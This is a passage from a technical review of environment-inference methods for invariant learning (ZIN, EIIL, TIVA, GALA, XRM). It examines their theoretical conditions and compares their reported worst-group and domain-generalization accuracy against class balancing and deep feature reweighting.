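Here Φ is the representation, ω is the classifier that all environments share, and R is the ordinary average loss. Rₖ weights each example's loss by its probability of belonging to environment k, and ωₖ is a classifier fitted to that environment alone. Each bracket measures how much a separate classifier would improve on the shared one. IRM requires the shared classifier to be optimal in every environment, which makes all the brackets zero. Maximizing over ρ selects the partition that violates this requirement most.

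Lin and colleagues use a simpler procedure in their experiments. They replace the brackets with the gradient penalty from IRMv1, learn ρ while training a model by ERM, and then fix ρ and train with the penalty. They criticize EIIL because its two stages can't be optimized jointly, but their own procedure also has two stages. The main remaining difference is that EIIL can assign every example freely, while ZIN's partition depends only on Z.

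### The two conditions

Let H(Y | A) be the lowest average loss that a classifier can reach when it predicts the label from A. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this is the conditional entropy. ZIN identifies the invariant features under two conditions:

1. H(Y | Xᵥ, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | Xᵥ) for every partition ρ(Z).
2. For every spurious feature Xₛ, some partition ρ(Z) makes H(Y | Xₛ) − H(Y | Xₛ, ρ(Z)) at least as large as a positive constant C.

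The first condition means that the environment gives no information about the label beyond what the invariant features already give. If some partition violates this condition, the maximization can find that partition, and the penalty then makes the model drop an invariant feature. The second condition means that, for every spurious feature, some partition based on Z makes the feature's relation to the label differ between environments. Without such a partition, the feature incurs no penalty, and the model keeps it because it improves predictions.

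Lin and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary for ZIN, though other methods may not need them. The proofs make further assumptions, one of which fails if the invariant features predict the label perfectly. Adding a spurious feature to them then carries no penalty. Waterbirds comes close to this case, since the bird itself determines the label.

An experiment with simulated locations shows what happens when each condition fails. The invariant feature matches the label 80% of the time everywhere. The spurious feature matches it 99.9% of the time in one half of the area and 80% of the time in the other. Which half a point is in depends only on its second coordinate.

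| Z | Condition 1 holds | Condition 2 holds | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| both coordinates | yes | yes | 77.3% |
| second coordinate | yes | yes | 77.2% |
| first coordinate | yes | no | 16.8% |
| inputs | no | yes | 26.0% |
| inputs and label | no | yes | 58.9% |

ERM scored 16.6% here, so ZIN gains nothing from the irrelevant coordinate. EIIL scored 58.7%, almost exactly ZIN's score when it can use the inputs and label.

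### Freely assigned weights

Lin and colleagues say that EIIL violates the first condition. EIIL can assign each example to an environment separately, so it could choose the label split, which puts each class in its own environment. The environment then determines the label, so H(Y | Xᵥ, ρ(Z)) drops to zero.

With this much freedom, training with ZIN's objective would be equivalent to ERM. If there are two classes and two environments, putting each class in its own environment lets each environment's classifier predict perfectly, so every Rₖ(ωₖ, Φ) is zero. The remaining terms add up to (1 + λ) · R(ω, Φ), which is the ordinary loss multiplied by a constant, and no other partition gives a larger value.

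However, the first condition covers every partition that Z allows, because ZIN may choose any of them. A particular partition can depend on the label without doing harm. For example, the agreement split depends on the label, yet shape still looks invariant under it. EIIL finds this split on Colored MNIST because the label split gives its frozen colour classifier a penalty of zero. The proof thus shows that EIIL could choose a harmful partition, not that it does. On MCOLOR, EIIL fails because of its reference model, not because it chooses the label split.

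### Results with auxiliary variables

In the main simulation, Z is time, and the spurious feature's agreement with the label changes halfway through the period. The table shows accuracy on the worst of four test environments.

| Spurious agreement in the two halves | Invariant agreement | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM with true environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% and 70% | 90% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
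| 99.9% and 70% | 80% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| 99.9% and 80% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| 99.9% and 80% | 80% | 15.1% | 56.4% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| 99.9% and 90% | 90% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| 99.9% and 90% | 80% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 64.7% | 65.3% |

ZIN is within 0.7 points of IRM in every row. EIIL does worse than ERM only in the first row, which is also the only row where the invariant feature is clearly the better predictor overall (90% against an average of 85%). This matches its behaviour on Colored MNIST.

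With simulated locations, ZIN even beat IRM, which scored 70.0% in the setting used to test the two conditions. IRM received four labelled environments there, but they were two pairs of duplicates, and ZIN merged each pair.

On the first real dataset, the models trained on the prices of houses built up to 1950 and predicted the prices of newer ones, with the year of construction as Z. The mean squared error was 0.334 for ZIN, 0.476 for ERM, 0.963 for EIIL and 0.446 for IRM with the training period divided into decades. Adding the year to HRM lowered its average error from 0.462 to 0.422 and slightly raised its worst-case error, although Lin and colleagues report that the addition made both HRM and EIIL worse.

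On CelebA, the task was to recognise smiling in a sample where most of the women smiled and most of the men did not. Lin and colleagues withheld gender from ZIN but supplied as many as seven other annotated attributes, including blond hair, eyeglasses and big nose.

| Method | Extra information | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 47.6% |
| EIIL | none | 50.5% |
| ZIN | one attribute | 47.6% |
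| ZIN | four attributes | 63.5% |
| ZIN | seven attributes | 67.3% |
| IRM | environments based on gender | 75.0% |

Using one attribute didn't help, but using seven closed about 72% of the gap between ERM and IRM. Attributes such as blond hair are related to gender, so together they can partly replace the missing label. But they are annotations of individual images, the kind of information that environment inference is meant to do without. One of the seven, high cheekbones, may violate the first condition, since smiling raises the cheeks.

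The land-cover task is to classify vegetation from satellite measurements, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa. ZIN scored 66.1% with latitude and longitude as Z and 62.5% with climate variables, compared with 58.3% for ERM. EIIL reached 64.8% without any auxiliary variable, so most of the gain over ERM did not require one. Lin and colleagues say the score was lower with climate variables because climate carries information about land cover, which violates the first condition. Location should have the same problem to some degree, since it largely determines the climate.

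In all these experiments, the researchers chose Z from what they knew about the data. Lin and colleagues advise against using any variable that directly causes the label or results from it. Checking the first condition in full would require knowing the invariant features, which the method is supposed to find.

*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes statistical checks for constructed environments. One requires the environment E to share at least 0.05 nats of information with some single input feature. Another compares how much E reveals about the label with how much it reveals about an ERM model's predictions. The paper treats a difference near zero as evidence that the inputs account for the link between environment and label. The agreement split on Colored MNIST is a counterexample to both checks. By calculation, the split shares no information with shape alone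 or colour alone, so the first check would reject it, even though IRM can learn shape from it. The second check gives a difference of zero, even though the environment and the colour together determine the label.

### TIVA: searching the inputs for the variable

In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) try to choose Z automatically. Their method, TIVA, looks for a part of the input that is independent of the label and infers environments from it.

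Suppose a hospital assigns patients to scanners at random, and image graininess depends on both the scanner and the disease. The scanner is then independent of the disease, but the relation between graininess and disease can differ between scanners, which shows that graininess is spurious. The scanner's independence from the disease is also evidence that graininess does not cause the disease. If it did, the scanner would affect the disease through graininess, and scanner and disease would be related unless another influence exactly cancelled the effect. TIVA assumes that no such cancellation occurs, a property called faithfulness.

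TIVA gets around the impossibility theorem by making this assumption. The alternative process still exists, but faithfulness excludes it. Tan and colleagues prove that, under faithfulness, a variable independent of the label cannot be an effect of the label, so it satisfies ZIN's first condition. They also assume that the inputs contain such a variable and that it can expose every spurious feature. Lin and colleagues' counterexample has no such variable, because both features depend on the label.

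For tabular data, TIVA trains a model with an adjustable gate on each column and a penalty for open gates. It then uses the columns whose gates stayed closed. But a gate can also close because another column makes that column redundant, so a closed gate does not prove that the column is independent of the label. For images, TIVA trains a network to produce features from which a second network cannot predict the label.

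The proof concerns single variables in a causal graph and does not carry over to learned features. On Colored MNIST, one such feature is whether X₁ (shape) and X₂ (colour) match. They match in 67.5% of images with either label, so this feature is independent of the label. But among images with X₁ = 1, the label is 1 in 94% of cases when they match and only 35% when they don't. Partitioning on this feature would make shape violate the invariance condition more strongly than colour, for which the corresponding figures are 94% and 65%.

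TIVA had an average error of 0.305 on house prices and an accuracy of 68.3% on land cover, both better than ZIN's. On CelebA, its worst test accuracy was 60.3% with learned features but 45.7% with selected ones, which was below ERM's. In the hardest simulation, TIVA scored 34.8%, far below ZIN's 64.7%.

The land-cover inputs included latitude and longitude as ordinary features, and the house data include the year of construction. According to *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024), ZIN uses the auxiliary information only to divide the data, while TIVA adds it to the inputs. TIVA does not require anyone to identify the useful variable, but the dataset must still contain it.

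### GALA: assumptions about predictive strength

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) studies the same problem for graphs such as molecules, where the invariant feature is a part of the graph. It also begins with an impossibility result. Suppose the invariant part disagrees with the label 20% of the time, and the spurious part disagrees 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other. In the pooled data, both disagree 20% of the time, so they are interchangeable.

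Chen and colleagues replace the auxiliary variable with two assumptions. Variation sufficiency requires that every spurious part's relation to the label changes between some of the training environments. Variation consistency requires that the invariant and spurious parts differ in predictive strength in every environment, and is intended to ensure that the same one is always stronger.

They claim that the second assumption resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, but it does not. In process 1, the spurious feature is stronger in both environments (80% and 90%, against 75% for the invariant feature). In process 2, the invariant feature is stronger in both (85%, against 80% and 70% for the spurious feature). Both processes satisfy both assumptions yet produce the same pooled data.

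The GALA method trains an assistant model, usually by ERM, and separates the graphs it classifies correctly from those it misclassifies. It then looks for the part of the graph that the two sets have most in common within each class. Besides the two assumptions, the theorem behind GALA requires that the spurious parts in the two sets share no information once the label is known, and that the size of the invariant part is given. A researcher therefore has to choose an assistant that makes the right kind of mistakes, much as EIIL needs a suitably biased reference model.

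GALA did well in synthetic tests whether the invariant or the spurious part was the stronger predictor of the label. When the invariant part agreed with the label 80% of the time and the spurious part 70%, GALA scored 83.7% and ERM 75.7%. When the spurious part agreed 90% of the time instead, GALA scored 76.4% and ERM 51.4%. But no two of the four synthetic datasets differ only in which part is invariant and which is spurious, so the experiment doesn't test the ambiguous case. On a graph version of Colored MNIST, GALA reached 68.9% and ERM 21.6%, but the comparison includes no version in which colour is invariant. On six drug-discovery datasets, GALA beat ERM by 0.8 to 3.8 points.

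### Information from the structure of the data

Sometimes the way people organized the data provides information that the inputs and labels lack. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* assigns each recorded trajectory to a single environment, even when the number of environments is unknown. The method relies on the recorders' knowledge that all the points in a trajectory obey the same law, and the algorithm cannot split those points between environments by label or error.

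*Invariance Learning based on Label Hierarchy* uses target-task data from a single domain and data from several domains that has only coarser labels. For instance, someone might have photographs from many places labeled as cat or dog, but breed labels from only one place. The method also uses the coarsely labeled data to choose hyperparameters. People still have to collect data from several domains, but they can label it more cheaply.

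Metadata remains useful even when the environments are known. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023) uses it to decide which environments should share an invariant model.

### Recorded environments can also be insufficient

Recent theory shows that much depends on how environments differ, even when they are labelled. In an example from *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two environments leave two possible answers, because one feature looks invariant on its own and so does its combination with a second feature. A third environment rules out the combination. A more optimistic result, from *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026), is that two auxiliary environments besides the original one are enough to identify an entire causal graph, provided that the graph has no cycles and its mechanisms are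 invertible.

Two other papers give conditions that the environments must meet. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that it is statistically impossible to recover the invariant features if the environments are not diverse enough. Its main criterion, much like ZIN's second condition, is that differences between environments expose every spurious direction. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) also requires that leaving out an invariant feature makes the remaining relation unstable, and that no spurious feature can exactly compensate for the omission.

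Patel shows that these requirements can fail separately. Environments may not expose the label's effects if they change only its causes, and may not show which causes are needed if they change only its effects. Testing for invariance is also difficult in practice. Two natural test designs that should have wrongly rejected invariance 5% of the time did so 49% and 100% of the time. An algorithm that infers environments must meet the same requirements without a person who knows how the environments differ.

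### Attributes from pretrained models

Vision-language models add knowledge from outside the dataset, which EIIL and TIVA do not use and the impossibility theorem does not cover. They are trained on images paired with text and place both in a shared space, so they can label an image by finding the description closest to it.

*Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) uses such a model, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP compares each image with text descriptions of the spurious attribute, such as different backgrounds, and assigns the image a value for that attribute. These values provide pseudo-groups for a reweighted loss, which is used to train a prompt for the final classifier. No one has to label each image, but a person or another model must first propose the attribute so that the descriptions can name it.

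*Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) describes how its authors made that judgement. For each category, they picked five training images at random and generated heatmaps of them. They also consulted Wikipedia and asked ChatGPT for advice. They then decided themselves whether each attribute belonged to the main object, answering "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and treated every "No" as spurious. This rule assumes that everything outside the object is irrelevant, which would be wrong if the task were to recognise habitats.

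Naming more attributes also creates more groups. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) defines the number of groups as the number of classes times the number of values of each attribute. With two classes and ten yes-or-no attributes, there are 2,048 groups, which leaves about two training images per group in Waterbirds. Someone therefore has to decide which of the proposed attributes matter.

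Colored MNIST and MCOLOR have the same distribution of images and labels, so the images and labels alone cannot determine which feature to discard. A vision-language model could label the shape and colour of every digit in both datasets, but choosing between the two features would still require information about how Lin and colleagues assigned the labels.

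## Comparison with plain training and with direct use of a few labels

Environment inference has two simpler alternatives. A team without group labels can train normally and balance the classes, which needs only class labels. A team with a few group-labelled examples can train on them directly, instead of using them only to tune an inference method. A fair comparison would give every method the same data, network, tuning effort and labels, but few published comparisons do all of this.

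### Balancing the classes

*Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) argued for two simple baselines, sampling the groups equally and discarding examples until the groups are the same size. For equal sampling with the true groups, Wang and colleagues list published results of 87.6% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA and 72.0% on CivilComments. Group DRO averages only about two points more on these datasets.

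Without group labels, the same techniques can still balance the classes. *Change Is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SubpopBench, a widely used benchmark for such comparisons that includes twenty algorithms and a dozen datasets. Pezeshki and colleagues followed its protocol when they tested XRM, the twin-network method. They tried ten hyperparameter settings per method, chose one by validation accuracy, and repeated it with ten random seeds. Where no groups were available, they selected models by accuracy on the worst class.

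The table shows worst-group accuracy from these experiments. The third column gives the best test result from three ways to balance the classes: equal sampling, discarding examples, and Group DRO with the classes as groups. This choice slightly favors class balancing. The fourth column shows ordinary ERM models selected by accuracy on XRM's inferred validation groups.

| Dataset | ERM | Best class balancing | ERM, selected by XRM's groups | Group DRO on XRM's groups |
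|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 67.3% | 66.4% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 54.3% | 68.4% | 58.6% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 69.7% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 67.2% | 67.2% | 64.7% | 72.2% |
| MetaShift | 64.2% | 72.5% | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| ImageNetBG | 78.4% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 78.2% |

Inference adds more than 20 points over class balancing on Waterbirds and CelebA, 2 to 5 points on MultiNLI, CivilComments and MetaShift, and nothing on ImageNetBG. On MetaShift, more than half of the gain over ERM comes from using the inferred groups to choose among ordinary models. XRM also involved more tuning, because it searched ten settings for its twin networks before searching ten for Group DRO.

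The two large gains come from datasets with one strong spurious feature. Dominoes also has such a feature, and the gains there are large too. Each image has a handwritten digit above a picture of a garment or a vehicle. The digit matches the label 99% of the time in training and 50% at test, while the lower picture always determines the label. With garments, Pezeshki and colleagues report 50.7% for ERM, 86.7% for Group DRO on XRM's groups and 85.3% for Group DRO on the true groups. With vehicles, the figures are 48.3%, 68.8% and 69.4%, in the same order.

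### A wider comparison without group labels

Gourabathina and colleagues compared more methods without group labels in training or validation, again selecting models by worst-class accuracy. One baseline, classifier retraining (CRT), trains a network by ERM and then retrains its classifier with the classes balanced. The table gives worst-group accuracy. MARLA is their own method, so comparisons among the other rows are more independent.

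| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 41.7% |
| CRT | 76.3% | 69.6% | 65.4% | 67.8% | 74.6% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% | 60.4% |
| EVaLS | 80.7% | 58.3% | 40.6% | 38.9% | 69.1% |
| Evidential Alignment | 78.9% | 65.7% | 65.6% | 48.4% | 74.5% |
| MARLA | 90.1% | 82.8% | 69.7% | 71.6% | 75.3% |

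CRT beats JTT on all five datasets, though only by 0.3 points on MultiNLI, and beats EVaLS on all of them except Waterbirds. On CheXpert, where the smallest class is very rare, CRT gains 33 points over ERM, and MARLA adds less than a point more. All the methods lose average accuracy in achieving this gain, from 88.6% for ERM to 79.3% for CRT and 79.6% for MARLA.

EVaLS and Evidential Alignment did much worse here than in the papers that introduced them. On CelebA, EVaLS dropped from 85.3% to 58.3% and Evidential Alignment from 84.4% to 65.7%. Differences in the retraining data or the selection rule may explain the drops, since both methods originally retrained on validation images and EVaLS used inferred environments to select models. Whatever the cause, their published gains are sensitive to the setup. The JTT figures for the first four datasets are identical to the published ones that Pezeshki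 and colleagues quote, so they may not come from a new run.

Class balancing also depends far less than JTT on group labels for tuning. When Gourabathina and colleagues selected CRT models by performance on the worst true group instead of the worst class, CRT's results changed by at most 0.8 points on these datasets. JTT beats CRT on Waterbirds and CelebA when group labels are available for tuning, but CRT is the safer choice without them.

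But balancing the classes can also do harm. On the MIMIC-IV hospital records, sampling the classes equally lowered worst-group accuracy from 72.1% to 45.6%, while a milder version, which weights the classes in the loss, left it unchanged. On GRACE, the heart-patient registry, equal sampling lowered it from 93.3% to 86.1%, a smaller drop than those of JTT and AFR. Even when group labels were available for tuning, JTT reached 90.2% on GRACE and AFR 87.6%, both below ERM. ERM's worst-group accuracy there was already close to its average accuracy of 95.1%.

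### Training on the labelled groups

Pezeshki and colleagues object that a team with group-labelled validation data could use it to train the last layer instead of tuning an inference method. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed in 2022, does this:

1. Train a network by ERM on the ordinary training data.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Take the same number of held-out examples from each true group.
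4. Retrain the last layer on this balanced set by ERM.

The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, so the largest balanced set has 4 × 133 = 532 images. In that set, the background no longer predicts the label, so the new last layer has to use other features. Like AFR, the method can only use features that the frozen network has learned.

Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA, 2022) trains a model on the labelled examples to predict the spurious attribute, applies it to the unlabelled training examples, and runs Group DRO on the predicted groups. Unlike EIIL and JTT, it doesn't have to assume that a reference model relies on the spurious feature, because the labels specify the attribute. The labels also remove the ambiguity between Colored MNIST and MCOLOR, since an annotator would mark colour in the first and shape in the second.

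Wang and colleagues collected published results for these methods and sorted the methods by their use of group labels. The first row shows the best result on each dataset among JTT, CnC and AFR, so no single method achieved all three figures.

| Method | Use of validation groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of JTT, CnC and AFR | tuning | 90.4% | 88.8% | 69.3% |
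| SSA | training and tuning | 89.0% | 89.8% | 69.9% |
| DFR | training and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| XRM with Group DRO | none | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% |

DFR beats JTT by about 6 points on Waterbirds and 7 on CelebA, although both use the same kind of labels and DFR needs much less compute. Its lead over the best inference method on each dataset is at most 2.5 points. XRM averages 83.1% without any group labels, compared with 83.8% for DFR. These numbers come from different protocols, so a gap this small can't be used to rank the two methods.

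Training on the labels isn't always better. In published MultiNLI results collected by Ye and colleagues, DFR scored 70.8%, below JTT at 72.6% and AFR at 73.4%. They also ran a more closely matched comparison on CheXpert, in which every robustness method used the same half of the validation set. DFR scored 72.7%, AFR 72.4% and JTT 60.4%. The difference between DFR and AFR is well within the variation between runs. ERM scored 22.0%, about 20 points below its result in the table above, so the baseline itself can vary a lot.

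The number of rare examples also matters. JTT kept its accuracy on CelebA when the validation set contained only about 18 blond men. A balanced set built from those would have 72 images. The last layer of ResNet-50, a standard image network, takes 2,048 features as input and could easily overfit so few images, whereas choosing among a few settings requires much less information. This would fit Qiu and colleagues' report that when only a few group labels are available, AFR, which uses them only for tuning, can significantly outperform a leading method that trains on them.

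DFR can also run without group labels, presumably by balancing the classes instead of the groups. Gourabathina and colleagues report 89.0% for this version on Waterbirds and 73.7% on CelebA, which are 3.9 and 14.6 points below the published results with group labels. The larger gap on CelebA makes sense because, as with Evidential Alignment, balancing the classes also balances the groups in the Waterbirds validation set but not in CelebA's.

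ProME's refitting step evened out the differences between its partitions on Waterbirds, and its final score of 93.1% is almost the same as DFR's 92.9%. On Colored MNIST, Wang and colleagues compared the two under the same protocol, and ProME scored 75.8% against 70.9% for DFR. ProME's results varied by about 5.5 points between runs, but with ten runs each, the difference is unlikely to be only noise. Colour may dominate the small network's features so strongly that refitting the last layer can't recover all the information about shape.

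### When the labels cover only some groups

Using labels directly assumes that they cover the groups that matter. Gourabathina and colleagues prove a limit on what Group DRO can guarantee when the labels miss one. Any division of the data into two or more groups contains at least one group such that, if it is omitted, either ERM is already optimal for the worst of the remaining groups, or some solution that is optimal for them does worse than ERM on the omitted group.

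Suppose there are two groups, and Group DRO trains only on group 2 and beats ERM there. It must then do worse than ERM on group 1. Otherwise its average loss over both groups would be lower than ERM's, but ERM has the lowest average loss. The result doesn't show that every omitted group does worse, or how much worse a group would do.

Their experiments with partial labels compare the options directly. They revealed one identity at a time on CivilComments and either race or gender on CheXpert, where they measured accuracy over combinations of the two. The table averages the results over the choice of revealed attribute.

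| Method | Use of the partial labels | CivilComments | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | tuning | 48.0% | 41.7% |
| CRT | tuning | 62.5% | 71.2% |
| DFR | training the last layer | 64.9% | 63.7% |
| Group DRO | training and tuning | 64.3% | 69.8% |
| MARLA | tuning | 66.0% | 73.4% |
| Evidential Alignment | tuning | 61.7% | 75.7% |

On CivilComments, training on the partial labels scores about two points higher than class balancing. On CheXpert, DFR with labels for one attribute scores more than seven points lower than class balancing. DFR without any group labels scored 75.8% on CheXpert, so balancing by a single attribute appears to have hurt performance. However, DFR's results on CheXpert varied by more than 10 points between runs, and the rarest groups in the test set are tiny, so it is safer to conclude that labels for one attribute offer no clear advantage over class balancing on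 this dataset.

The networks in these comparisons are also old by current standards. Ye and colleagues, Gourabathina and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all used ResNet-50 for their main image experiments and BERT, a language model from 2018, for text. The clearest evidence on stronger pretraining is still the 2022 comparison by Paranjape and colleagues, in which EIIL did worse than ERM on waterbirds on land. It is still unclear whether XRM or MARLA would keep its advantage over class balancing with a much larger pretrained model.

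### Unseen domains

The comparisons so far concern rare groups that also appear in the training data. For domains absent from training, the main reference is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced the DomainBed test suite and found that specialized methods had trouble beating ERM once ERM was carefully tuned under the same conditions.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM on five DomainBed datasets, holding out each domain in turn and training on the others. For each combination of method and held-out domain, they tried ten settings and chose among them by average accuracy on validation data from the training domains. They used the environments in CORAL, which they describe as the best single-model method in the suite. The table gives average accuracy over the held-out domains.

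| Dataset | ERM | CORAL, recorded domains | CORAL, XRM's environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 78.0% | 77.9% | 77.7% |
| PACS | 83.4% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| OfficeHome | 65.5% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.0% | 48.5% | 49.6% |
| DomainNet | 31.7% | 42.0% | 35.9% |

Excluding DomainNet, the recorded domains improve on ERM by 1.3 points on average and the inferred environments by 1.1. The DomainBed finding therefore still largely holds in these results, even for the suite's strongest single-model method with the true domain labels. The exception is DomainNet, where the recorded domains improve on ERM by 10.3 points. Part of that gain may reflect a poorly tuned ERM baseline, because the gains elsewhere are so small and ten settings may not be enough for a dataset with 345 classes.

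XRM matches the recorded domains in most of these averages mainly because neither source of environments helps much. The averages also mask larger gains and losses on individual domains. On PACS, XRM's environments raised accuracy on sketches from 72.6% to 79.2%, but lowered it on cartoons from 80.7% to 77.3% and on art paintings from 84.7% to 81.9%. Using the recorded styles as environments gave most of the gain on sketches without either loss. Pezeshki and colleagues report a control with random environments only on PACS, so on the other datasets part of the difference from ERM could come from CORAL itself.

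### Why inferred environments may not look like domains

Suppose two hospitals contribute the same number of chest X-rays, and a printed marker in the corner matches the diagnosis 90% of the time at hospital A and 80% at hospital B. A reference model that uses only the marker misclassifies 10% of A's images and 20% of B's. Splitting the images by whether the model misclassified them gives one environment with a third of its images from A and another with 53% from A, so neither corresponds closely to a hospital. This split is better than the hospital labels for training a model not to rely on the marker, because the marker is always wrong in one environment and always right in the other.

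Inferred environments are less useful for other differences between the hospitals. If A's scanner also produces higher contrast than B's, both inferred environments contain a mixture of high- and low-contrast images. CORAL, which aligns features across environments, would then push the model only weakly to ignore contrast, whereas with the hospital labels it would push strongly. A model trained with the inferred environments could therefore make errors on images from a third hospital with even lower contrast.

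XRM's environments matched the recorded styles in PACS only loosely. Pezeshki and colleagues measured an average normalized mutual information of 0.19 over the seven classes, where 0 means the two divisions are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. They also ran XRM on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with no recorded environments. One environment contained typical images, such as planes in blue skies and deer on green landscapes, and the other less typical ones. They argue that inferred environments don't need to match recorded ones if they support invariant learning. That is reasonable when background is the problem, but a split between typical and unusual photographs may not help with a change of camera or location.

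Gourabathina and colleagues define groups by age and sex on GRACE and by race and gender on MIMIC-IV and CheXpert. Their medical results therefore measure fairness across patient groups and don't settle how well the methods work at new hospitals. CivilComments uses the standard split from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, but it also tests known groups of comments.

The closest test of a change in location is Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras at different sites. It is also the only one of the five DomainBed datasets where XRM's environments gave a higher average than the recorded ones. XRM scored 5.9 points higher at one held-out location and 3.4 points lower at another. Pezeshki and colleagues give no error bars for these results, so XRM's average advantage of 1.1 points could be noise.
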